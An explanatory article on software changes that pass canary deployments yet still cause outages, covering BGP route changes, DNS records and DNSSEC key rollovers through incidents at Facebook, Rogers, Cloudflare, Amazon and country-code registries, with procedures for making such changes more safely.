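# Software changes whose global or delayed effects canary deployment cannot catch

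## What a canary tests and which changes escape it

In a canary deployment, engineers first apply a change to a small part of a live computer system, called the canary, and compare that part with the unchanged rest. If the canary works properly, they extend the change to the whole system. Otherwise, they remove it before it reaches most users. The name comes from coal mining. In 1913 the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed carrying a caged canary into the mine because dangerous gas would overcome the bird before it overcame the miners.

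Canary deployment works well for most releases, which are new versions of programs that handle many similar requests. Other changes can pass a canary and still cause an outage. Some take effect everywhere at once. Some work correctly for months, then fail on a particular date or when they encounter unusual data. Others permanently destroy information.

### How a canary release runs

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes a standard canary deployment. The team deploys the new version to a slice of the service, say 5% of its traffic. This slice is the canary, and the rest is the control group. Both handle live requests for a while, and the team or an automated program compares their failure rates and response times. If the two look alike, the team widens the release. If the canary is clearly worse, the team does a rollback,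 returning the slice to the previous version.

In Google's worked example, a defective version fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to a 5% canary instead of everywhere reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1% (0.05 × 0.20). The canary and the rest of the traffic need separate measurements because an extra 1% in the total can go unnoticed among ordinary errors, while a 20% failure rate in the canary is easy to see when the rest of the traffic has almost no failures.

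In *Canary analysis*, an article on practice at Google and the navigation company Waze, Davidovich and Chamley advise against comparing the canary with servers already in production. Those servers have had time to fill their caches (stores of recently used data that speed up answers), so they may perform better for reasons unrelated to the change. They recommend instead starting a control group on the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of machines and the same kind of traffic.

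At Google, a central program called the Canary Analysis Service compares the canary with the control. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report in *Canary Analysis Service* that it handles hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate rollout tool sets up the canary, then sends the service the two groups and the period to compare. The service returns a verdict but never changes anything in production, and the rollout tool then continues the rollout, rolls it back or alerts a human. The service runs a list of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and a single unexpected failure fails the release. The verdict is PASS, FAIL, or NONE if the service could not reach one. The designers left out a confidence score so that each rollout tool would not need its own rule for when to act.

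The service also learns from past releases which differences are normal, so an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually cause the service to treat that release's differences as normal.

Davidovič and Beyer phrase the service's test as "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" The service compares the canary and control groups without checking whether either is healthy, so a change that hurts both equally can earn a PASS.

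A canary is often only the first stage of a staged rollout, in which engineers release a change in growing steps and monitor the system between steps for a set period, called the bake time. Amazon Web Services' *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes starting on a single server or similar unit and continuing in larger and larger waves. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's typical bake times as at least one hour after each single-server stage and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave.

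Canary deployment is meant to limit the blast radius, the share of users, machines or data that a faulty change can harm. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer giving his personal view in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, notes that releasing in steps reduces the harm from a fault if somebody is watching between the steps, but does not make a fault less likely.

### How much canaries catch

Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley report the figure without explaining how Waze arrived at it, and Davidovich worked there, so it is best read as an insider's informed guess.

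A quarter is a lot of outages to avoid, but it is less than one might expect given how many outages begin with a release. Google attributes a majority of its incidents to new versions of programs or to configuration changes. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that bad deployments triggered well over 75% of outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, when new versions quickly took over all customer traffic. The companies probably define incidents differently, so their figures shouldn't be subtracted from one another. Still, the figures are consistent with many changes causing outages without failing a canary.

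Better evidence is hard to get. CloudKitchens reports that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, but no one can know how many of them would have caused outages. Davidovič and Beyer's team at Google had the same difficulty. It considered deliberately ignoring some failures to see what happened, but decided that too many other factors affect the size of an outage for this to give a clear answer. Instead, it reviewed large past outages and picked out those that the service could have prevented but had not. This is a sensible way to improve a canary system, but it leaves out the outages that no canary could have prevented.

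### What must hold for a pass to mean something

A pass is good evidence that the rest of the system will be fine only under four conditions:

1. The effect of the change stays inside the slice.
2. The slice meets the same inputs as the rest of the system will.
3. Any harm shows within the bake time.
4. Rollback restores the earlier state.

In Google's example, a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail while it runs. If the effect spreads beyond the canary, or the fault appears only after the rollout is complete, the share of traffic exposed rises from 5% to 100%. If rollback does not work, the damage continues until engineers find another fix.

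Leaks are common because the canary and the control usually share databases, networks and other infrastructure. They can also share a client. Google describes a client that sends two requests in a row. The canary answers the first, and its answer changes the second, which goes to the control. When harm spreads this way, both groups can get worse together and the comparison shows little or nothing. Google therefore recommends watching absolute limits as well as the comparison. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other firms' websites, builds such limits into its release system. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a service that must return server errors on fewer than 0.1% of requests.

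Some changes reach all servers together, so a canary cannot test them on a small group first. For years Cloudflare released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. But it sent configuration, the settings that govern how the software behaves, to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces two large outages, in November and December 2025, to that gap. Because the gap came from Cloudflare's tooling, new tooling could close it, and the 2026 follow-up to *Code Orange* reports that most internal configuration changes now go out in steps. Engineers cannot stage a change in the calendar this way, because a new year reaches every server in a time zone at the same moment.

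The condition about inputs can also fail in more ordinary ways. Brooker observes that faults tend to appear when a system does work, so an idle canary can run all night without showing whether the release is safe. Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run during quiet hours is likely to miss them. Faults triggered by an input that nobody has sent yet are harder to catch. A canary tests a release only against the data that arrives during the test, so faulty code can pass and then sit on every server for months if no request reaches the faulty part.

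Google's service needs at least five minutes of data. Davidovich and Chamley want at least 50 measurements of each quantity, which can take several hours. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one job. These recommendations all depend on harm appearing soon. Brooker calls this a hidden assumption and doubts it somewhat, citing a long outage at the gaming platform Roblox that began with a design fault nobody had noticed for a long time. A longer canary catches more rare faults but slows the release, and it still misses failures set for a much later date, such as a certificate expiring next spring.

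Rollback is the condition that engineers most easily take for granted. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives a small example of how it fails. A new version starts compressing data before writing it to disk. The team then finds an unrelated fault and returns to the old version, which cannot read the compressed files because it does not decompress them, even though each version works on its own. Brooker makes the more general point that once a change has corrupted, lost or leaked data, rolling back will not repair the damage.

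### Sorting a change before release

The conditions translate into questions that a team can ask about any change before it goes out.

How far a change's effect reaches depends on who acts on it, which may be a much larger group than the machines that receive it. Speed matters too, because monitoring takes time. A new DNS record (an entry in the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses) reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, so an analysis like Google's, which needs five minutes of data, would start long after most servers had the record. A change that reaches both a machine and its backup can also make them fail together, so the backup doesn't help. Brooker considers a machine that is down one month in a year, and so available about 92% of the time. Two such machines give 99.3% availability if they fail independently, since either can carry the load, but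 only 92% if they fail together. He counts deployments among the main reasons why machines fail together.

Heavy traffic, a rare kind of request, a malformed file or a date might trigger a failure. If the trigger is unlikely to occur while the canary runs, the team has to produce it in a test. Both of Cloudflare's outages involved code written on the assumption that its inputs would always be valid, and it is easy to make a broken input to test such code.

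Whether a canary catches a harmful change depends partly on the delay to observable effect, which is the time from the change taking effect to the first visible sign of harm. It also depends on which measurement the harm would affect. Dauginis and Chen describe a release that accidentally deletes an endpoint, an address where a service accepts requests. The canary then has no figures for that endpoint to compare with the control's.

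A team may be unable to undo a change if its repair tools depend on the thing that is changing. During Cloudflare's November outage, its bot check, Turnstile, went down. The customer login page used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare's staff also lost time because security systems blocked them from tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed with more than 200 employees.

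Changes to internet routes can fail both this last question and the one about reach. Facebook (2021) attributes its October 2021 outage to a single maintenance command that disconnected its data centres worldwide. According to Communications of the ACM, Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew the routes to themselves, so nobody outside could reach them although they were still running.

The table lists the kinds of change that most often get past a canary and the conditions each one breaks. Several break more than one condition, and for those the table gives the most important ones.

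| Change | Condition it breaks | Why a canary can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Routes (announcements of which internet addresses a network can reach) | The effect stays inside the slice | Other networks act on an announcement and pass it on, so a small trial does not confine it |
| DNS | The effect stays inside the slice; rollback restores the earlier state | Outside machines keep an answer for a set period, so a wrong one spreads and outlasts its correction |
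| Certificates (files that vouch for a server's identity) | Harm shows within the bake time | The certificate works on every machine until the day it expires |
| Clocks | The slice meets the same inputs | The troublesome date has not come; when it does, canary and control meet it together |
| Dormant code | The slice meets the same inputs | No request or file has yet reached the faulty part |
| Schemas (the layout of stored data) | The effect stays inside the slice; rollback restores the earlier state | Canary and control share a database, and the old version may be unable to read what the new one writes |
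| Bulk deletion | Rollback restores the earlier state | The command runs without errors, and the old software comes back without the data |

### An ordinary release, for contrast

Suppose a food-order service like CloudKitchens' gets a new way of estimating delivery times. The new version reads the same data as the old one and stores data in the same format. The service runs on 18 servers, and the team adds two more: a canary running the new version and, for comparison, a freshly started server running the old version. The canary is one of 20 servers, so it gets 5% of the orders.

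The effect reaches only the customers whose orders go to that server. Almost any order can trigger a fault in the estimate. At 1,000 orders a minute, the rate in Dauginis and Chen's example, the canary handles 50, so a serious fault should show quickly. To undo the change, the team sends those orders back to the old version, using deployment tools that do not rely on the order service. If that takes three minutes, the fault has affected at most 150 customers. Rollback restores the service, but some of those customers may still need an apology or a refund.

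Even this release does not fully meet the conditions. A canary run on a quiet morning does not test the release under dinner-rush traffic, which is a reason to keep the later stages running through a dinner rush. Dauginis and Chen also thought 150 customers were too many, so they changed their system to divide traffic by percentage, independently of the number of servers, so that a canary could be smaller than one server's share.

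Now suppose the same release also stores orders in a layout that the old version cannot read. Dauginis and Chen have seen outages of this kind in which the canary had *lower* error rates than the other servers, because only the canary could handle the new layout. A test for whether the canary is worse would have passed the release. CloudKitchens now also follows requests end to end across its most important services and checks whether the business operations they carry out still succeed during a release.

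## Changing internet routes

Even when a network operator tries a route change on a single router, other companies' routers act on it and pass it on, so the trial can affect networks on another continent.

### How routes spread and disappear

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network makes its servers reachable by announcing a block of addresses, called a prefix, to its neighbours. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own network number to the path and passes the announcement on, so routers elsewhere learn which networks to cross to reach that block. When a router has routes for two blocks that both contain an address, it uses the route for the smaller block.

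A withdrawal spreads in the same way. The network's routers send their neighbours a message that the route no longer exists. Each neighbour deletes the route, switches to another if it has one, and passes the update on, without any check that the operator intended the withdrawal.

A route withdrawal does not reach every router at once. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) describes how a router that has lost its direct route may switch to a path through a neighbour that has not yet processed the withdrawal. When that path disappears a moment later, the router tries the next one, a process called path hunting. The BGP standard recommends leaving 30 seconds between updates, which reduces the number of messages but makes each round of the hunt longer.

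Cloudflare measured the effect by withdrawing a small test block of addresses while leaving a larger block that contained it in place. Most major networks took about six minutes to settle on the larger block, and Cloudflare has seen stuck routes cause problems for more than ten minutes in other cases. During that time, packets looped between networks that kept forwarding them to each other. When a less well-connected internet provider made the withdrawal, the loops lasted only about 20 seconds. New announcements caused no loss in either test. APNIC's *BGP Zombies at NANOG 93* describes how researchers outside Cloudflare also look for stuck routes, using test routes that appear and disappear on a two-hour cycle.

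The speed of a rollback depends on the type of mistake. An operator who withdraws a route by mistake can fix it quickly by announcing it again, provided they can still reach the router. Mistakenly announcing a small block of addresses can take longer to undo, because the fix is a withdrawal, which can take longer to spread than an announcement.

A route leak is an announcement that travels further than it should, and how far it should travel depends on who pays whom. *BGP Role model*, by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, describes the two usual relationships: customers pay a provider for access to the rest of the internet, and peers exchange traffic, typically for free. A network should therefore pass on routes from a provider or peer only to its own customers. If it passes them to another provider or peer, it offers to carry traffic between networks that do not pay it to, often over links too small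 for the load.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

According to Facebook, an earlier failure led to the BGP withdrawals during its outage, and the software that made them was working as designed. Many retellings instead describe the outage as a BGP mistake.

Facebook connects its buildings through a private backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Large data centres hold the data, while smaller sites link the backbone to the public internet and run the DNS servers for names such as facebook.com. During routine maintenance that day, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down every connection in it. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

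As a health check, the DNS servers withdrew the BGP routes to themselves if they could not reach the data centres. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact with the data centres at once and withdrew its routes.

In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx report that Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later and came back at about 21:20. Some other Facebook addresses kept their routes, but they were of little use because nobody could look them up. Apps and users kept retrying, and DNS resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, had to handle 30 times more queries than usual.

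The rule works well when only one site loses contact with the data centres. Several sites can announce the same addresses, so when one withdraws, other networks send their queries to another and users notice nothing. If all the sites lose contact in the same minute, the cause is probably something they share, and no healthy site is left to take over. Testing the rule by disconnecting one site will not reveal this problem.

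A limit on how many sites may withdraw their routes together would help, but it is awkward to build because a site that has lost the backbone cannot use it to check on the others. The site could instead look for their routes on the public internet, after a random delay so that the sites don't all check at the same moment, and keep its own route if the others are gone. The drawback is that an isolated site may keep giving out old DNS answers. Facebook's apps would still have failed with the backbone down. But the company says the total loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools its engineers use to investigate outages, and some of those might have kept working.

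The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. The out-of-band network, a separate emergency path to the equipment, was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems* on a mailing list for network operators, asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band network, and which command could have had such an effect. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, Facebook had nothing to add.

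Facebook then sent staff to its data centres. Communications of the ACM repeats news reports that they could not get in. Facebook says they did get in, but that it took time because the buildings are hard to enter, the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, and staff first had to activate special access procedures. The company still considers the everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

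After restoring the backbone, Facebook brought traffic back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all the traffic at once could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Facebook drew on its experience with "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

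Fred Cohen, a security consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, called Facebook negligent, arguing that no single act should have such consequences. He was judging from outside the company, but Facebook's account mentions no safeguard other than the audit tool. A team that relies on such a tool can at least test it regularly by disconnecting it from the real routers and sending it a command it must block.

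### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Nine months later, a change that the Canadian telecoms company Rogers had rated low-risk took down its network. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home and business services for about a day, and many could not reach 911.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, explains how deleting a filter crashed Rogers's core routers. The company's distribution routers held internet routes received through BGP. A filter on these routers kept the bulk of the routes out of OSPF, the protocol that routers inside the network used to find one another. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted the filter while tidying up the configuration. The distribution routers then passed full BGP tables into OSPF. This exhausted the memory and processing power of the core routers, which began to fail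 within two minutes. A limit on how many routes a core router accepts could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not configured one.

The deletion was part of the sixth of seven phases in a core network upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase high-risk and later ones medium. Its scoring algorithm lowered a change's risk rating when earlier changes had succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to low. At that rating, the change did not require laboratory testing, extra scrutiny or senior approval. Xona Partners notes that industry practice treats a change to this kind of filter as high-risk, regardless of how earlier changes went.

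In a staged rollout, success at one step is evidence about the next because both steps deploy the same change. Rogers's phases were different changes within one project. Five successful phases were some evidence that the team worked carefully, but not evidence of how the core routers would behave without the filter. Rogers has since replaced its risk-rating algorithm, and Xona Partners finds that the new one would have rated the change high-risk. Xona also says that the new algorithm is complex and that its quality can only be judged in use.

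Like Facebook, Rogers had trouble reaching its own equipment. Its management network ran over the core that had failed, and most of its staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections to talk to one another. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was sending out SIM cards from other operators.

Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Rogers had made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to roll back. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and overlooked the distribution routers that were flooding them. After finding the fault, they restored service in stages and limited how fast phones could reconnect, a lesson from an outage in April 2021.

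### One router in Miami

Cloudflare's route leak of 22 January 2026 comes closest to a canary, because the change went to a single router. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) explains that the company no longer needed to send traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami, so an automated change removed the list of Bogotá addresses from the rules that determined what the Miami router announced.

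A typical rule applied only if the address was on the list and the route was "internal". Removing the list left only the second condition. The router's software counts any route that arrives over Cloudflare's own backbone as internal, even if Cloudflare originally got it from another network. The router therefore announced all the backbone's routes for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, to its neighbours in Miami.

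Some of those routes belonged to Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Cloudflare was offering them to Lumen, one of its own providers. Traffic for other companies began arriving in Miami and congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta. Some of this traffic never reached its destination because Cloudflare's filters discard traffic that is not for its own services or customers. The discarded traffic peaked at about 12 gigabits per second (Cloudflare, 2026).

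The automation ran at 20:25 UTC, the network team began investigating at 20:40, and an operator reversed the change by hand at 20:50. The people harmed included users of networks that had no part in the trial, even though limiting a fault to one machine and rolling it back within 25 minutes would be a respectable result for a canary of an ordinary web service. Keeping the change to one router still helped, because only the neighbours in Miami received the leak directly and Cloudflare had only one router to repair.

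Cloudflare had made nearly the same mistake in July 2020, when engineers trying to take some load off Atlanta switched off the address list inside a rule instead of the whole rule (Cloudflare, 2020). Atlanta's router then sent all its routes to the rest of the backbone with a preference of 200. Other sites gave the routes to their own servers a preference of only 100, so their traffic went to Atlanta instead. Traffic across Cloudflare's network fell by about half, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

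In the Atlanta, Miami and Rogers incidents, someone removed a restriction and a router began sending out far more routes than before. Reviewers can easily miss this risk because the change looks like a small deletion.

### A safer procedure

Most checks on a route change have to happen before the first router receives it. The steps below combine the remedies that Cloudflare and Xona Partners propose with the checks that were missing in these outages.

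1. Simulate the resulting routes. The team loads the current and the proposed configuration into a model or laboratory copy of the network and feeds both the routes that the real network receives. It then works out what each router would accept, use and announce. The number of routes has to be realistic, since Rogers's flood would probably have done no harm in a laboratory with a few hundred.

2. Compare the two sets of routes. In Miami, the comparison of the configuration text showed nine deletions of one list, all of them intended. A comparison of the routes would have shown a mass of new announcements from a change that was only supposed to remove some, which is reason enough to stop. Cloudflare is adding an automatic check for empty or faulty rules, which is narrower but would catch this pattern.

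3. Cap the number of routes that one change can withdraw, and block any change that removes the last route to a service. The tool should count routes in the simulated result, because one line of configuration can affect thousands. Cloudflare's withdrawal of customer prefixes in February 2026 is the sort of event that such a cap is for. New announcements need a cap of their own.

4. Apply the change with a commit that reverts unless confirmed. The engineer sets a timer, say ten minutes, and the router restores its earlier configuration if nobody confirms the new one in time. The timer runs on the router itself, so it works even when the change has cut the engineer off.

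5. Keep independent access. Rogers now has a physically separate management network, and backup connections from other companies at its operations centre and other critical sites. The separation should extend to everything an engineer needs during a repair, including logins, name lookups, telephones and doors.

6. Rehearse the loss of the whole network, including the restart. Rogers had held drills before 2022, but they had not revealed that staff would be unable to call one another.

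A planned withdrawal can also avoid most path hunting. Cloudflare advises customers who are moving a block of addresses off its network to announce the same block from the new location first, wait a few minutes, and then withdraw the old route. Routers then have another route to the same block when the old one is withdrawn.

Commits that revert automatically unless an engineer confirms them offer less protection than they seem to. An engineer who checked only that the router still responded would have confirmed the change in Miami, where the router was working normally. Confirmation should depend on which routes other networks are receiving, which public collections of BGP messages show. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback, and Xona Partners considers it unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. The core began failing long before a ten-minute timer would have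 run out, and restoring the filter would not necessarily have brought back routers that had already crashed.

After these checks, it still makes sense to change one router first, if it is the right one. BTW Media describes a Cloudflare change in June 2022 that went through a dry run, peer review and a stepped rollout. None of the early steps included a location with a particular network design, so the problem went unnoticed until the change reached 19 such locations and caused an outage.

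### What neighbours and routers can block

Other networks can refuse some bad routes, and routers can refuse to send them. Each defence covers a particular kind of mistake.

According to Cloudflare, a prefix limit closes a BGP session, the connection between two routers, when more routes cross it than the operator expects. It can stop a leak of thousands of routes but will miss a leak of ten. Closing the session also causes an interruption. Cloudflare accepted this when it announced limits for its backbone after the Atlanta outage, because its sites can work without the backbone. Limits between Cloudflare's own routers don't help when the extra routes go out to other companies, as they did in Miami.

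Route-origin validation checks route announcements against signed public records of which network may announce which addresses. It protects against a network that announces someone else's addresses as its own. It would not have detected the Miami leak, because the leaked paths to Meta's addresses still ended at Meta.

A newer system called ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization) checks the path as well. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, which other networks can use to reject a path that goes down to a customer or across to a peer and then back up to a provider. Meta would have no reason to list Cloudflare as a provider, so Lumen could have rejected the path from Meta through Cloudflare if Meta had published a list and Lumen had been checking it.

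When Cloudflare described ASPA in February 2026, only two of the five regional internet registries let networks publish these lists, and much router software still needed changes. With ASPA, if a network leaves a real provider off its list, other networks may drop its traffic. A provider can still forge a path towards its own customer undetected.

The standard RFC 9234 works inside the router that would otherwise leak routes. The operator records whether each neighbour is a customer, a provider or a peer. The router marks routes that arrive from providers and peers as "only to customer" and does not send marked routes to other providers or peers, even if the rest of its configuration allows it. *RFC 9234 route leak prevention in the wild!* points out that this method does not depend on the signed records. It would probably have stopped the Miami leak at the source if the neighbours' roles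 had been set correctly, but at the time Cloudflare was still checking how well router manufacturers had implemented it.

None of these defences stops a network from withdrawing its own routes. Facebook's DNS servers were authorised to withdraw theirs, and a neighbouring network cannot tell from a withdrawal message whether the owner intended it.

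## Changing DNS records and DNSSEC keys

A DNS mistake can outlast its correction because thousands of machines outside the operator's control keep copies of the wrong answer. DNSSEC signs DNS answers so that forged ones can be recognised, but one bad signature can make a whole country's domains unreachable while the websites are running normally.

### How long a wrong answer lasts

When a phone needs the address of example.com, it asks a resolver, usually one run by its internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks the authoritative servers, which hold the domain's official records. It then caches the answer and gives it to anyone else who asks until the TTL (time to live) runs out. The domain's operator chooses the TTL and can change the record at any time, but cannot recall the cached copies.

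Suppose an operator publishes a wrong address with a TTL of one hour and corrects it 30 minutes later. The name is popular, so each resolver queries the name again as soon as its cached copy expires, and the copies expire at times spread evenly over the hour.

| Minutes since the mistake | Resolvers with the wrong address |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 30 (correction) | 50% |
| 45 | 50% |
| 60 | 50% |
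| 75 | 25% |
| 90 | 0% |

By the time of the correction, half the resolvers have picked up the wrong address. The other half still have the old, correct one and will fetch the corrected record next, so the error never affects them. A resolver that picked up the wrong address at minute 1 keeps it until minute 61, and one that did so at minute 29 keeps it until minute 89. No resolver drops the wrong address in the first half-hour after the correction, so an engineer could easily conclude that the correction had failed and change something else.

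If an operator publishes a wrong address and corrects it 30 minutes later, with a TTL of five minutes every resolver has the wrong address by minute 5, and all of them recover between minutes 30 and 35. With a TTL of one hour, half of the resolvers pick up the wrong address and keep it for an hour. The error lasts an average of 30 minutes per resolver in both cases, but with the shorter TTL the fault shows up quickly and ends soon after the fix. With a TTL of one day, only about 2% of resolvers would pick up the wrong address before the correction, but they would keep it for a day. Although a canary also exposes only a small share of systems to a change, the operator can roll a canary back and cannot do the same for these resolvers.

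In practice, recovery may not follow the TTL, because some resolvers ignore it and apply their own storage periods, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes. Half the resolvers may also serve far more or far fewer than half the users, since some serve millions of people and others a single laptop.

Resolvers also cache the fact that a name does not exist, which is called negative caching. A setting for the whole zone (the part of DNS that one operator manages) controls how long they do this, so lowering the TTL of a single record has no effect on it. Suppose a script deletes a popular record with a TTL of five minutes, the operator restores it after ten, and the zone's negative-caching period is one hour. By minute 5, every resolver has looked up the name again and cached its absence for an hour, so the ten-minute mistake causes an hour's outage for everyone. An engineer who looks up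 a new name before creating it can cause the same problem on a small scale, because the engineer's own resolver may keep reporting that the name does not exist after it works for everybody else.

### A safer way to change a record

Most of the waiting can happen before the change. Suppose a website is moving to a new server and its address record has a TTL of one day.

1. Lower the TTL to five minutes and leave the address alone.

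2. Wait out the old TTL. A resolver that fetched the record just before step 1 may keep it for a full day, and has no information about the shorter TTL until then. Some extra time is sensible because of resolvers that apply their own storage periods.

3. Change the address, and keep the old server running for users whose resolvers still have the old record.

4. Verify the change. The operator asks each authoritative server directly, since one may have missed the update, then asks several public resolvers and opens the site at its new address. The operator's own laptop is a poor test because it may have a cached answer.

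5. Raise the TTL again once the new server has handled a busy period. A longer TTL means fewer queries, and it keeps a name working for a while if its authoritative servers disappear, as Facebook's did in 2021.

The usual shortcut of doing steps 1 and 3 together achieves almost nothing, because resolvers receive the short TTL and the new address at the same time. The procedure also doesn't work for some records about a domain that are held in its parent zone, such as .com. The registry sets the TTL there, so the domain's operator cannot lower it and has to wait for it to expire.

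Some DNS services can return the new address in, say, 5% of answers. This is a canary for the new server, but it does not test deleting a record or changing the zone's signing keys.

### Amazon's empty record

Large cloud services change their DNS records too often for anyone to follow these steps by hand. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's automation for updating DNS records emptied the Northern Virginia region's record for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. Amazon's summary of the outage describes a race between two copies of the same program.

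One program, the Planner, monitored the machines that accept DynamoDB requests and wrote plans listing the addresses that DynamoDB's domain name should return. Amazon ran three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, to apply the newest plan even if one copy failed.

That night one Enactor became unusually slow. Before starting, it had confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional name, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan there, which the slow Enactor overwrote. Meanwhile the fast Enactor had begun its clean-up, which deleted plans many generations out of date, including the old plan now in force. The deletion removed every address from the record and left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

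A canary would have been unlikely to catch this, because each program worked as designed and the failure required an unlucky order of events. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have prevented the failure, as would a rule against deleting a plan that is in use. A simpler safeguard, which does not require anyone to foresee the race, is to refuse to publish an empty record for a running service, much like blocking any change that removes the last route to a service.

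The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored it at 2:25 a.m. By 2:40, cached answers had expired and customers could reach DynamoDB again. But Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. EC2 needs DynamoDB to renew the leases it keeps on its physical machines, and many of them lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew them all, which took so long that renewals timed out and had to start again. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system to break the cycle.

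EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send to new servers. Health checks counted servers still waiting for their settings as failed and removed them, although they would soon have worked. The DNS part of the recovery took about 15 minutes, close to what the TTL implied, but the rest took another 11 hours.

### Why DNSSEC mistakes look like attacks

DNSSEC connects each signed domain to the root of DNS through a chain of trust. A signed zone publishes its public keys in DNSKEY records and signs its records with the matching private keys. Its parent zone publishes a fingerprint of the child's key, called a DS record. Until July 2026, for example, the root zone had a DS record for the key of .al, Albania's domain, and .al had DS records for the signed domains below it. A validating resolver, which checks signatures, starts from its own copy of the root's key and checks each link down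 to the name it is looking up.

If a signature is wrong or missing, a resolver that checks signatures cannot tell an operator's mistake from a forgery. The standard requires it to reject the answer, and it returns an error called SERVFAIL. Resolvers that do not check signatures still accept the answer, so a DNSSEC outage affects only some of a website's users.

Replacing a key, known as a key rollover, requires waiting for cached records to expire, as changing an address does. APNIC recommends publishing the new key beside the old one and leaving both in place for at least one cache lifetime before signing with the new one. The operator should then keep the old key until the signatures made with it have expired from caches. If the parent's DS record refers to the old key, the parent also has to publish a new DS record before the operator removes the old key.

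Each wait is calculated from a TTL and becomes wrong if someone changes the TTL. In May 2023, DNSSEC validation failed for about 13 hours on .nz, New Zealand's domain. According to CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data*, the TTL of its DS records had risen from one hour to one day, but the key rollover still used the old timing. The article also cites a volunteer list of DNSSEC outages, with several hundred entries going back to 2009.

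Slack's 2021 outage came from a rollback. Its third attempt to sign slack.com left some users without service for 24 hours, CircleID reports. Slack's engineers later explained that they had signed the company's other domains without trouble, but none of those had a wildcard record, which supplies an answer for any name that lacks a record of its own. slack.com had one, and Amazon's DNS service, which Slack used, had a bug in its signed answers for wildcards. Some resolvers treated those answers as proof that certain Slack names had no address.

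When users reported errors, the engineers withdrew the DS record from .com and stopped signing the zone. But resolvers could cache the DS record for a day, and those that still had it rejected every answer for slack.com because the answers were unsigned. It is safer to withdraw the DS record first and keep signing the zone until every cached copy has expired. The extra signatures do no harm, because a resolver without the DS record treats the zone as unsigned.

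### Germany and Albania, 2026

A similar failure affected .de, one of the largest country domains, on 5 May 2026. DENIC, the registry that runs it, carried out a scheduled key rollover and published signatures that did not validate. According to CircleID, a growing share of .de domains, including those of large shops, banks and government sites, became unreachable over the next three hours as cached records expired. DENIC traced the fault to a code change that its test scenarios had not covered.

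Signing is optional for .de domains, and Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed* puts the signed share at about 3.6%. The outage also hit unsigned domains, because a validating resolver needs signed proof from .de that an unsigned domain has no DS record. Without this requirement, an attacker could remove a signed domain's DS record and switch off its protection. An NSEC3 record provides the proof for a range of names, ordered by their hashes. IT-Administrator's *Kurzer Ausfall, große Wirkung* reports that an analysis by the security company Blackfort found a bad signature on one such record. The bad signature took down the railway's bahn.de and the news site spiegel.de, which did not use DNSSEC and shared no infrastructure.

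Patch Day Alert also describes bad signatures on .de's own keys, which would have put every .de domain at risk. Its account and Blackfort's can't both be complete, and Blackfort's was an early one. Blackfort also put the repair about two hours earlier than CircleID, which gives a time shortly after midnight in Germany. Many German internet providers' resolvers did not check signatures, so a large share of users noticed nothing. IT-Administrator suggests this is why public reports were slow to appear.

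Two months later it was Albania's turn. Cloudflare gives this timeline for 3 July 2026:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 14:15 | The .al operator publishes a new key and stops serving the old one. The root's DS record still refers to the old key. |
| About 17:00 | The operator removes the new key without restoring the old one, so .al has no keys at all. |
| 17:15 | Cloudflare has suspended validation of .al for all users of its public resolver. |
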